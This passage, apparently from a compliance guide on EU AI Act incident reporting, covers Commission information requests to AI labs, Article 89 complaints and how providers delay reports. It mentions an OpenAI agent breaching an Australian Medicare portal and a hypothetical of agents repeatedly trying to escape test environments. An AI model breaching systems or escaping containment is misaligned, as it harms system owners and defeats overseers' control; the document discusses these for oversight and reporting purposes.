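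The first formal requests date from 29 August 2026, less than a month after these powers began, according to Mondaq. One set covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients of the first set. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

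The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in October may have been the August letters. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes Virkkunen describing requests on the same three subjects, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Commission had not disclosed the letters' legal form. By early December the Office had not announced any evaluation, corrective measure or fine over these incidents. So both companies received a formal request despite their early contact, though that contact may still count in their favour if the Commission considers a fine.

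The AI Office does not depend on the provider to start this process. Under Article 89, companies that build products on a model can complain to the Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. A provider that told its business customers about a flaw without telling the Office should expect one of them to pass the information on.

### How reports end up late

The most common mistake is probably waiting for certainty. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, it took a month to tell the government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first. Australia is outside the AI Act, but a month would be far too long under any of the Code's incident deadlines. A company can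 also find out whom to contact at each authority before it has anything to report, so that it doesn't have to use a general inbox.

Companies can also split one pattern into many minor events. If agents try to leave their test environment 40 times and staff close 40 separate tickets as harmless, nobody may notice that the attempts are getting further each time. The Code lets signatories combine similar serious incidents in one report, but it has no rule for adding up events that are minor on their own. Fernández Ashman and colleagues make a similar criticism of the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems, citing the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to each other and wiped nearly a trillion dollars off market prices within minutes. A provider can reduce the problem by grouping events by suspected cause and reviewing the whole group when a third event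 is added.

Knowledge can also stay within one team. In the hospital case, the evaluation team knows that the model can break into hospital networks, and the team that monitors accounts knows that a user has mapped one. As in the worked example on thresholds, two independent signals together may justify a full report when one alone would not. Each team could then be right not to report based on what it knows, even though the company should. Someone has to see both findings on the day they arrive, and the chief risk officer is the obvious choice.
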